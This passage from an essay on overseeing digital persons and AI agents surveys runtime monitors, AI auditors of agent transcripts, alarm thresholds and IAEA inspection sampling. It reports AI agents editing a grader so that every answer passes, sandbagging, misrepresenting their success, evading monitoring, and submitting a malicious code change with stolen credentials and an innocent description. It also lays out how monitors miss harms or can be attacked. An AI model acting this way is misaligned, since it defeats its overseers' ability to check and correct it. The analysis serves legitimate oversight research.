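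An overseer could in principle find out by rewinding the person, changing the file and running them again, but Christiano's encrypted homes are designed to prevent this. Without rewinding, the overseer has only one record to judge from.

#### Promises with no deadline

Schneider's other example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever. Suppose a digital person asks their operator for more memory and waits a year. The operator has not yet broken the rule, because it might grant the request tomorrow. The same is true after a thousand years, so the monitor never has grounds to act.

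A deadline of 24 hours turns the rule into a safety property, but Schneider's monitor still cannot enforce it, because stopping the operator's software does not stop the clock. If the deadline is instead a number of steps in the operator's program, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the program before it reaches that number, although the person still has no memory.

This limits what a monitor can do to protect digital persons. It can block an operator's command to delete one of them, but it cannot make a neglectful operator look after them. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a merchant who has taken a customer's money from doing anything else before delivering the goods, but the merchant can still stop working.

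### Stricter rules block harmless acts

A monitor that cannot enforce a rule exactly may be able to enforce a stricter one. If it blocks every message a person tries to send after reading a file, the file's contents cannot leak in a later message. But it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. If the hospital worker normally sends 100 messages a day and opens the file after the tenth, the monitor blocks the other 90, even if none of them would have revealed anything about the patient.

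This formalizes the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A stricter rule blocks every act the old rule blocked, but it may also block more harmless ones. At the extreme, a rule that forbids every act lets no harmful act through but makes the system worthless. The same trade-off applies to Auto GCAS, which enforces a margin above the terrain and so may stop a dive from which the pilot would have recovered. Reviewers who judge how suspicious an output looks also face it, because they can raise false alarms.

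The method works only if obeying the stricter rule guarantees obedience to the original one. A ban on payments above 10,000 dollars is easy to enforce, but a fraudster can get around it by sending several smaller payments. The ban could also block honest house purchases.

Monitors that halt a program are easy to combine. If ten of them watch the same program, it can do only what all ten allow. An overseer can therefore split a complicated policy into small rules and give each its own monitor, but adding a rule can only restrict the program further.

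Monitors that substitute their own actions can conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A system that avoids the ground first may carry the aircraft over the boundary. Overseers of digital persons would face similar conflicts. A rule that protects a patient's privacy might require silence when another rule requires a warning that the patient is in danger.

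### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, show that a monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. Their model, the edit automaton, can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. They require it to be sound, meaning that its output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't affect a program that already obeys the rule.

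Suppose a company requires its digital accountant to enter every payment in a ledger, and the accountant always pays first and makes the entry afterwards. The accountant is breaking the rule until it makes the entry, so a monitor that can only halt it would have to stop every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment while letting the accountant carry on as if it had gone through. It then releases the payment and the entry together once the accountant makes the entry, and never releases the payment otherwise.

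This method can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when its record up to that point satisfies it at infinitely many points in the run. All safety properties are renewal properties, as are some properties that allow temporary violations.

Monitors still cannot enforce some other rules. Suppose a library requires readers to return every book eventually. A reader borrows books one and two, returns one, borrows three, returns two, borrows four, and carries on like this for ever. Every book comes back, but after the first loan the reader always has at least one out. A monitor that held back every action until no books were out would hold them back for ever, even though the reader is obeying the rule.

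Holding also fails when an action has to reach the outside world to be useful. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor cannot hold a message until it sees what the program does with the real reply, because no reply will come until the message is sent. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have. If a digital person kept their signing key inside an encrypted home, a monitor outside could block their signature but not produce one.

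The pretence raises a further problem when the program is a person. An accountant who wrongly believes a supplier has been paid may make promises based on that belief. The overseer could tell them the payment is pending, but they might then act differently, perhaps waiting for it to clear before making the ledger entry that would release it.

### Actions a monitor can stop and actions it can only observe

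Schneider's clock shows that a monitor may observe an event it cannot prevent. Later theoretical work divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can stop, and others that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can always prevent a violation by stopping controllable actions.

Small changes of wording can therefore make a rule enforceable. A monitor cannot enforce "File a safety report every 24 hours", because it can neither write the report nor keep the deadline from passing. If it controls payments, though, it can enforce "Make no payments if the last safety report is more than 24 hours old". The new rule gives the person a strong reason to file a report but does not guarantee one.

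The same act can change category as it proceeds. The monitor can stop a digital person's order to a chemical supplier while the order waits for approval. Once the order has gone out, the monitor may see the supplier's confirmation but can no longer prevent delivery. On a live video call, the monitor can stop one of the person's sentences only by delaying the whole conversation. To enforce a rule, an overseer has to place the monitor before the point where the act becomes irreversible.

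### How far the comparison with flight goes

In aviation, the dynamics are known, engineers can define the bad state, and there is a safe fallback. A monitor of digital persons would often lack these advantages.

Some actions of digital persons resemble the aircraft case. A robot arm has a top speed, engineers can mark the space it must not enter, and it can usually stop. A spending limit also works well, because a balance falls only through payments, the limit is a number, and refusing a payment rarely does much harm.

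Most conduct is less predictable than an aircraft's flight. Physics limits how far an F-16 can fall in a second, and the monitor needs that limit to calculate its margin. The effects of a message have no comparable limit. The same sentence might be ignored, or it might start a run on a bank. The main difficulty is predicting which effects a message will have. The speed of a digital mind matters less, because the monitor can hold a message indefinitely, but holding it does not reveal what it will do once sent.

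The bad state is also harder to describe. Auto GCAS uses a terrain map, but there is no equivalent for fraud or manipulation. Whether a statement is fraudulent depends on what the speaker knew and what the listener had agreed to, and much of this may never appear in the record. Even for autonomous aircraft, writing the specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verification, according to one researcher quoted by Hobbs and colleagues.

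Auto GCAS also serves the pilot's own aim, since almost no pilot means to hit the ground, so its designers could include an off switch. An overseer could hardly offer one to a digital person who might intend harm. The proofs cover a hostile controller only if it acts through commands that the monitor checks. A capable mind might look for an action that the model leaves out, or it might attack the monitor itself, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as one more target for intruders.

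The lack of a safe fallback may be the most serious difference. Refusing an order for chemicals is usually safe because little gets worse while the order waits, but refusing a surgeon's next command halfway through an operation could kill the patient. The overseer would need a trusted backup that could keep the patient alive until another surgeon took over. Auto GCAS can rely on a crude backup because pulling up takes much less skill than flying a mission. Keeping a patient alive mid-operation may take nearly as much skill as finishing the operation, and a trusted system weaker than the surgeon may not have that skill.

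Pausing the digital person seems to be a more general fallback, and Schneider's monitor does the same when it halts a program. An ordinary program loses only time, but a person may miss a deadline, a conversation or a chance to defend themselves, and the loss grows with the speed of the society around them. If everyone they know runs 1,000 times faster than a human, they would miss almost six weeks of their friends' lives during a one-hour pause for human review.

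## AI reviewers of AI agents: missed harms and false alarms

A monitor reading a digital person's letters, contracts and purchase orders has to judge how suspicious each one looks, and it will sometimes be wrong because it has no equivalent of Auto GCAS's terrain map.

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. A monitor that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate, so *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores AI monitors on both missed harms and false alarms, using 3,010 examples that pair misbehaviour with harmless conduct.

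The most relevant measurements so far come from AI agents. These agents already produce more text than people can read, so their overseers have started using other AI models to read it.

### Hall and Thompson's test of AI auditors

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026), the political scientists Andy Hall and Dan Thompson tested how well five AI models could spot misbehaviour in the records of AI agents. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. Two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Hall and Thompson suspect that different instructions would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to the wording of an earlier study so that the results would be comparable.

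The earlier study was *MALT* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It contains 10,919 transcripts, each recording one agent's work on one software or research problem. People reviewed 2,690 of them and judged 1,014 to be harmless. Most of the others show either reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) or sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one could). In one case of reward hacking, an OpenAI model changed the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. All the auditors that Hall and Thompson asked about this case recognised it as cheating.

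An auditor scores each transcript, and the overseer sets the threshold score for an alarm. With the threshold set so that 5% of harmless transcripts raised an alarm, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. METR's own best monitors had caught 87% and 78%, respectively, at the same false-alarm rate.

The sandbagging figure is probably too optimistic. METR found no severe, naturally occurring cases of sandbagging, so it made examples by telling a model to underperform and then editing mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript.

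Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors like these are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of bad behaviour, because the false alarms multiply as the overseer tries to catch more. They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The reason is that an overseer who knows a monitor's error rates can correct for them:

share that is harmful = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

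If a monitor with 80% detection and 5% false alarms flags 650 out of 10,000 transcripts, the harmful share is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. The overseer knows that about 200 transcripts are harmful, but only 160 of those are among the 650 flagged transcripts, and the overseer cannot tell which ones without checking.

A rate of 2% is realistic for some kinds of misconduct by current agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Severe attempts to avoid monitoring were about as common.

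### Transcripts without the reasoning

Many of these transcripts include the agent's written reasoning, which an encrypted digital person would not supply. METR's collection has it for 4,426 of the 10,919 runs. When METR hid the reasoning from its monitors, they became worse at detecting sandbagging but detected reward hacking about as well as before, although few of the reward-hacking runs had any reasoning to hide. METR suspects the results differ because cheating has to appear somewhere in the agent's code or commands, while sandbagging may be visible only in its reasoning.

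Digital persons would present the same problem. A digital bookkeeper who steals has to move money, and a monitor can find the payment. But one who deliberately overlooks someone else's theft may file the same report as a careless bookkeeper. An overseer who sees only outputs could compare the bookkeeper's work across many clients, and METR suggests a similar comparison across tasks for AI agents. This takes time, though, and it would not reveal a bookkeeper who deliberately overlooked a theft only once.

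An encrypted person would also leave less of a record of how they worked. An agent's transcript lists the commands it ran and the files it changed, but a digital programmer could do all of that inside an encrypted home and send out only the finished program. The monitor would have to find a flaw in the program without seeing the steps that introduced it.

### What $400,000 of AI review bought

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, all with written reasoning and many millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They relied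 on AI models to read most of this material, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

Hall and Thompson use this investigation to illustrate how much material future auditors will face. The investigation cost about $300 per transcript, though this figure is somewhat too high because the total also covered analysing the messages. Spending $300 a day on each of one million digital persons would cost an overseer about $110 billion a year.

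Routine checks cost much less than an investigation of this depth, and the price of AI review is falling quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how well AI models find errors in AI-written public policy research. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. Over 18 months, the share of errors that the best model found rose from around 30% to 99% on their main test. Detection may therefore improve much faster than the Hall and Thompson figures suggest, at least for errors that show in the finished work.

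The AI reviewers' judgement was unreliable despite the $400,000 spent. One reviewer missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the three researchers could only spot-check. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

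Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. METR found that its AI reviewers often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The reviewer that wrote up the case did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

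Anthropic hides an agent's own words from the monitor, which avoids some of the agent's influence on the monitor, and encryption would have a similar effect. A digital person could still put a misleading explanation into an email or an invoice.

### Ten harmful outputs among 100 million

In the example of one million digital persons, ten of the 100 million daily outputs are seriously harmful. A monitor that caught 98% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would be better than the auditors that Hall and Thompson tested. Each day it would flag about ten harmful outputs and one million harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100,000 would be real.

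A more selective monitor, possibly the same one with a higher threshold, might catch 70% of harmful outputs and flag 0.01% of harmless ones. That would mean seven real alarms and 10,000 false ones, or about one real alarm in 1,400.

The choice between them depends on who checks the alarms. The overseer's 1,000 reviewers can check 480,000 outputs a day at a minute each. The table assumes that they recognise every harm they look at, and that they choose alarms at random when there are too many to check. The second row uses the rates for sandbagging from the Hall and Thompson study.

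| Monitor | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms reviewers can check | Harms caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, reviewers check outputs at random | – | – | – | 0.05 |
| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | 8 | 5 million | 10% | 0.8 |
| 98% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 1 million | 48% | 4.7 |
| 70% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 7 | 10,000 | 100% | 7 |

The monitor with the lowest detection rate catches the most harm because the reviewers have time to check all of its alarms, and could spend 48 minutes on each. Every monitor in the table does better than random checks, even the one that produces five million false alarms.

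False alarms also affect the digital persons. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the average person would have one harmless output flagged every day, and that output might have to wait for a reviewer. With a rate of 0.01%, this would happen about once every 100 days, but lowering the rate that far would mean missing three harms a day, or roughly 1,100 a year.

The measured 5% rate applies to whole transcripts, which contain many actions. If the monitor judged each person's day as a single record, a 5% rate would produce only 50,000 false alarms. But each alarm would cover 100 outputs, so reviewers who spent a minute on each output would still get through only a tenth of the alarms. Judging whole days would help if the monitor could identify the suspicious part, or if it detected patterns that no single output revealed.

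Reviewers may not recognise every harm they see. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that auditors caught 51% of sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of harmless ones. With a lower threshold for flagging, they caught 82% but wrongly flagged 73%. If reviewers with the first pair of rates checked the selective monitor's alarms, each day they would confirm three or four of the seven real harms and wrongly confirm 3,100 false alarms.

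Better reviewers would produce a list short enough for a small team to investigate properly. If they caught 90% of the harms and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, the list would contain about six real harms and 100 false alarms. This works only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. But a harmless output that looks suspicious to the monitor may well look suspicious to the reviewer for the same reason.

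The overseer may also have to use a monitor that is weaker than the minds it checks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that detection accuracy depends on how strong the monitor is relative to the agent. A weaker but more trustworthy monitor can therefore miss more harms or block more useful work.

### Error rates too small to measure

The data that METR and Hall and Thompson used has too few transcripts confirmed as harmless to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. METR's human reviewers confirmed 1,014, so a single false alarm among them would be a rate of about 0.1%. Even with no false alarms, an overseer could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%. In the example, that would allow 300,000 false alarms a day.

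The overseer would need to review about 30,000 harmless records without one false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. The records would also need very accurate labels. METR has another 8,229 transcripts that it presumes to be harmless, but it expects 6% of those labels to be wrong, so an alarm that looks false might be correct in almost 500 of them.

Detection rates are difficult to measure because nobody knows about the harms that everyone missed. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that its employees had flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that this result reveals little if the employees only notice obvious cases. It recommends that companies create artificial harmful transcripts and publish the share that the monitor sends to human reviewers,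 and the share of those that the reviewers then escalate. It also recommends that companies publish what fraction of outputs they monitor and how long detection takes.

In artificial cases, the overseer knows how many harms there are and can measure what share the reviewer catches. These cases are less informative about a digital person who thinks of something the overseer did not, and the measured detection rate could be too high for the same reason as METR's figure for sandbagging.

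The method for estimating the frequency of harm also fails when harm is this rare. The monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about a million false alarms a day, and that number would vary by around 1,000 from day to day by chance. Ten harmful outputs would be too few to detect against that variation. If the overseer misjudged the false-alarm rate by even a hundredth of a percentage point, the estimated number of false alarms would be off by 10,000 a day. AI auditors can therefore estimate the frequency of misconduct that occurs in 2% of sessions, but not of a harm that occurs once in ten million outputs.

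### When to flag an output

An overseer can calculate how suspicious an output must look to be worth flagging. The calculation depends on the base rate, how bad each kind of mistake is, and the strength of the evidence.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the output is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the output is harmless. For example, if an order for an unusual pair of chemicals resembles one in 20 harmful outputs and one in 100,000 harmless outputs, its likelihood ratio is 5,000.

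An output can still be probably harmless despite strong evidence against it. Before the monitor looks at the order, the odds are ten million to one that it is harmless. The evidence reduces those odds by a factor of 5,000, to 2,000 to one.

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the output through is greater than the expected cost of stopping it:

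(probability of harm) × M > (probability of no harm) × F

Dividing both sides by the probability of no harm and by *M* gives:

odds of harm > F / M

These are the odds after the monitor has seen the evidence. They equal the likelihood ratio *L* multiplied by the odds beforehand, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) for a base rate of *p*. The rule is therefore to flag when:

L > (F / M) × (1 − p) / p

To justify an alarm, the likelihood ratio must exceed the odds that the action is harmless, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a miss.

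If a false alarm costs $1 (a minute of a reviewer's time and a short delay) and a miss costs $10,000, the threshold is 10 million divided by 10,000, or 1,000. The chemical order has a ratio of 5,000, so the monitor should flag it even though it is almost certainly innocent.

The rule needs a monitor whose scores reflect the strength of the evidence. METR asked its monitors to score transcripts from 0 to 10 and found that they rarely gave intermediate scores. Moving the threshold from 3 to 7 changes very little with such a monitor, so the overseer cannot choose freely between more misses and more false alarms. METR found that its best monitor, GPT-5, had less of this problem than the others.

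The base rate matters as much as the evidence, and the overseer has to estimate it. With the same costs but a base rate of 2%, the threshold would be about 0.005 instead of 1,000, and the monitor should flag nearly everything it could not clearly exonerate. Applying a threshold designed for common misconduct to very rare harms would give reviewers too many false alarms to handle, and the reverse would miss most of the common misconduct.

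### When a miss would be catastrophic

As the cost of a miss rises, the evidence needed for an alarm falls in proportion. With a base rate of one in ten million and a false alarm that costs one dollar, the thresholds are:

| Cost of a miss | Flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 |
| $1 million | 10 |
| $10 million | 1 |
| $10 billion | 0.001 |

At $10 million, the monitor should flag any output that looks even slightly more typical of harm than of harmlessness. At $10 billion, it should flag every output unless it looks at least 1,000 times more typical of harmlessness than of harm.

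Few monitors could ever clear an output to that standard. The one with 98% detection and 1% false alarms misses 2% of harmful outputs and passes 99% of harmless ones. When it passes an output, the likelihood ratio is therefore 0.02 / 0.99, or about 0.02, which is 20 times too high. Under the rule, the overseer should still stop the output, as they should whenever a miss costs more than about $500 million. If a miss costs $10 billion, this monitor would need to detect more than 99.9% of harmful outputs for its verdict of "harmless" to change the overseer's decision.

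The overseer would then have to flag all 100 million outputs, but the reviewers can check only 480,000. If the rest have to wait, the system blocks more than 99.5% of what digital persons try to do.

Ten disasters a day at $10 billion each would justify drastic measures, but much rarer disasters can produce the same threshold. Over a century, one million digital persons would produce about 3.65 trillion outputs. The threshold would again be 0.001 if just one of those outputs caused a catastrophe that cost $3.65 quadrillion. That is about 30 years of the world's current economic output, and presumably less than the destruction of civilisation would cost.

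The weakest assumption is that a false alarm always costs one dollar. That may be reasonable for the first delayed email, but stopping all 100 million outputs would bring a society to a halt. Even one delay could be disastrous if it held back a surgeon's command or a warning about an attack. Once reviewers have more alarms than they can handle, each extra false alarm may also keep them from checking a real one. *F* therefore rises with the number of alarms, which pushes the threshold back up. Anyone who considers only the harm from a miss can justify blocking anything by imagining a bad enough outcome.

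An overseer can also use different thresholds for different kinds of output. A five-dollar payment to a bakery and an order for synthetic DNA have very different base rates, and a mistake about the DNA could do far more harm. If only 1,000 of the daily outputs were orders to laboratories that could make something catastrophic, each of the 1,000 reviewers could spend a full working day on one order, and the other 99,999,000 outputs could go through a monitor with a much higher threshold. But one of those other outputs might be a message that persuades a human to place the order, so the laboratory would have to check orders from humans as well.

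## Nuclear safeguards: how much an inspection budget can detect

Reviewers who can check only some of the outputs may find nothing wrong even when something is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has decades of experience with this problem. Its inspectors measure civilian nuclear material to check that states are not turning it into weapons. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency identifies every plausible route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to take any of them.

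### Accounting for nuclear material

States declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors compare these declarations with the operators' records, count and weigh items, and take samples for analysis. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record what happens between visits. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA treats accounting as the fundamental measure and seals and cameras as complements.

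The inspectors plan around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, rather than looking for every missing gram. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

The IAEA also aims to notice a loss within a set time: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The one-month goal was still in use in July 2025, when the agency reminded Iran of it in a letter (IAEA, 2025). The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, so the IAEA could meet its one-month goal and still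 notice the loss too late.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships out 250. It should have 550 left, but the inspectors measure 546. The IAEA calls the 4-kilogram difference "material unaccounted for". Someone may have stolen the plutonium, or the difference may be a measurement error, because nobody can measure plutonium exactly when it is spread through powders, liquids and pipes.

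The agency generally accepts about a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 4 kilograms, the inspectors can raise an alarm only when more than about 9.3 kilograms seem to be missing. Someone who stole 8 kilograms would have a 63% chance of escaping notice. With a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, the chance would fall to about 5%.

An overseer who measured a data centre's electricity use would face the same difficulty. If the centre housed one million digital persons and the estimate's error had a standard deviation of 1%, the operator could run 10,000 more without the total looking unusual.

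Accounting works for plutonium because removing some leaves less behind. A thief can copy a digital person's code and leave the original in place, so an inventory of minds would show nothing missing. The overseer would have to account for resources a copy uses, such as chips and computing time. Christiano's counting devices would also help, because every authorised timeline needs its own device.

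### The inspection budget

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39% of the IAEA's regular operating budget of €436.1 million. Member states held the whole regular budget at its 2025 level and did not adjust it for inflation, although the agency was already safeguarding a record amount of material.

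That amount was more than 240,000 significant quantities in 2024, according to an IAEA statement reposted by Energy Jobline (2025). The verification budget therefore comes to about €700 a year for each potential bomb, not counting voluntary contributions. Spending the same on each of one million digital persons would cost €700 million a year, far less than the $110 billion for daily reviews as thorough as METR's investigation. But a store of plutonium may not change between visits, while each digital person in the example produces 36,500 outputs a year, so the overseer would have about two euro cents to spend on each output.

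### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds *N* containers and the operator has secretly emptied *D* of them. Inspectors open *n* containers at random. An emptied container escapes if it is among those they leave closed, which has a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that all of the emptied containers escape is about:

(1 − n/N)^D

The exact figure is slightly lower, because each emptied container that escapes takes up one of the unopened places. Let β be the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are willing to accept. Then:

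(1 − n/N)^D = β

Taking the *D*th root of both sides and rearranging gives the number of containers to open:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

The IAEA uses this formula as its basic rule for sample sizes and rounds the result up. For a store of 1,000 containers and a 10% chance of missing every emptied one, it gives:

| Containers emptied | Containers to open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 2 | 684 |
| 5 | 370 |
| 10 | 206 |
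| 100 | 23 |

Auditors with a small budget are therefore good at catching someone who breaks the rules many times but poor at catching someone who breaks them once.

Inspectors use the significant quantity to find the right row of the table. If each container holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, an operator who wants 8 kilograms must empty at least four. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which would require opening 55, 160 or 438 containers respectively. If each container held 8 kilograms, the operator would need to empty only one, and a 90% chance of detection would again require opening 900.

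The operator could instead take 8 grams from every container. Every container in the sample would then be missing plutonium, but the inspectors would have to detect a loss of only 0.4%. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick methods that detect an empty container and more precise ones that detect a small loss. Auditors face the same problem when an embezzler takes a few cents from each of many accounts.

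A digital person has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms to accumulate, so it doesn't have to break the rules more than once. One message may be enough to start a bank run. If one of the day's 100 million outputs is harmful, the overseer has to check 90 million at random for a 90% chance of finding it. With ten harmful outputs, 20.6 million checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one, still far more than the 1,000 reviewers can do.

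Finding one of the ten harmful outputs may also achieve less than finding one emptied container in a plutonium store. The container exposes the operator of the whole store, but the ten outputs may come from ten strangers, and catching one person does nothing about the other nine. The sampling rule is most useful against repeated offences by the same person. Even then, if reviewers check 0.48% of outputs, someone could commit about 480 harmful acts before the chance of catching at least one reached 90%. Catching one would stop the rest only if the overseer knew that all the acts came from the same person.

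The calculation assumes that nobody can predict which items the inspectors will choose. Some fuel fabrication plants send their operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in nearly real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, so the operator has to commit to a record before learning whether anyone will check it. An overseer could require data centres to submit running records in the same way.

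### Checks that can fail

The example so far assumes that inspectors recognise every emptied container they open. In practice, even honest inspectors may miss some. To detect a bad item, they must both select it and identify it as bad, and the IAEA separates the probabilities of these two steps.

If reviewers check 5% of outputs at random and recognise 90% of the harmful ones, the probability of catching a particular harmful act is:

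0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

A person who commits one harmful act has a 95.5% chance of escaping detection. If they commit 20, the reviewers have about a 60% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.955^20). After 100 acts, that chance is 99%.

These figures assume that reviewers have an independent 90% chance of detecting fraud in each act they review. But a 90% detection rate could also mean that they always recognise nine out of ten methods of fraud and never recognise the tenth. Someone who picked one of the ten methods at random and used it 20 times would still have about a 58% chance of being caught, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. After 100 acts the chance would be just under 90%, and it could never exceed 90%. Someone who knew which method the reviewers could not recognise could use it with no risk of being caught.

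### Deterrence

Even unlikely detection can prevent harm if the penalty is large enough. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose a violation brings a gain of *G* if nobody catches it. If the overseer does catch it, the violator loses the gain and pays a penalty of *P*. With a detection probability of *p*, the violation is a bad bet when:

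p × P > (1 − p) × G

Dividing both sides by *p* and by *G* gives:

P / G > (1 − p) / p

At a detection probability of 4.5%, the right-hand side is 0.955 / 0.045, so the penalty must exceed about 21 times the gain. Someone who could steal $10,000 would have to face a penalty of over $212,000. If thieves could keep what they stole even when caught, the penalty would have to exceed 22 times the gain.

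Many people could not pay a $212,000 penalty, which limits how much money an overseer could save by raising penalties instead of hiring reviewers. If the overseer could take at most $50,000 from the thief, deterrence would need a detection probability above one in six. Reviewers who recognise 90% of harmful acts would then have to check almost 19% of outputs instead of 5%. A severe penalty also does more damage when an innocent person receives it.

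If checks deter everyone, they find nothing, and the overseer is tempted to save money by stopping them. Violations then become worthwhile again. In the simplest version of the game, where neither player can make a binding promise and checks never fail, violations settle at a rate just high enough to make checking worthwhile. If a check costs $10 and catching a violation saves $10,000, one opportunity in 1,000 leads to a violation. Doubling the penalty does not change that rate, because the overseer responds by checking less often. To do better, the overseer has to commit to an inspection rate that deters violations and keep paying for it even when inspectors find nothing.

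All of this assumes that violators fear punishment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people could create or modify groups of minds to be willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, which would undermine legal systems that rely on personal punishment. They suggest that sanctions may have to target the group's goals or whoever created the minds.

Punishing the group can make repeated offences easier to deter. Suppose 20 copies of one mind each steal $10,000 for a shared cause, and each theft has a 4.5% chance of detection. The overseer then has a 60% chance of catching at least one copy. If catching one lets it recover all the money and fine the cause, a fine of about $132,000 is enough to make the plan lose money on average. That is 13 times the gain from one theft, whereas deterring a lone thief would take a fine of 21 times the gain.

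But a group that sends only one copy to steal once is as hard to deter as the lone thief. If that one act would achieve the group's goal or destroy the overseer, the threat of a later penalty might not deter it at all. Group penalties may also be unjust, because some copies may not have known about the plan.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors can only find falsified items in the places they sample. Before 1991, Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA regularly inspected what Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre where they had been visiting declared reactors. More frequent checks of the declared material would have done little to reveal the programme.

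The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to better verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Its existing powers allowed some of the new measures, such as collecting environmental samples in places inspectors already visited. Others needed new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol gives the IAEA more information about its nuclear activities and access to more places.

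Inspectors collect environmental samples, often just dust, by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. Laboratories then examine particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across to identify the type of uranium or plutonium they contain. This evidence can last for decades. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concerns undeclared material and activities at three places in Iran that the agency believes were part of a structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. A digital mind leaves no comparable trace on a server that its owner has wiped.

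Even with the protocol, establishing that a state has no secret programme takes a long time. In 2024 the protocol was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could say this only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities.

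Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities unless Iran applies the protocol again.

The agency has also lost track of material that Iran did declare. It estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. Inspections stopped that month when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. A year later, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, despite its goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

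A declaration is of little use to a monitor that cannot visit the declared site. Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. Inspectors had still not been allowed in by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

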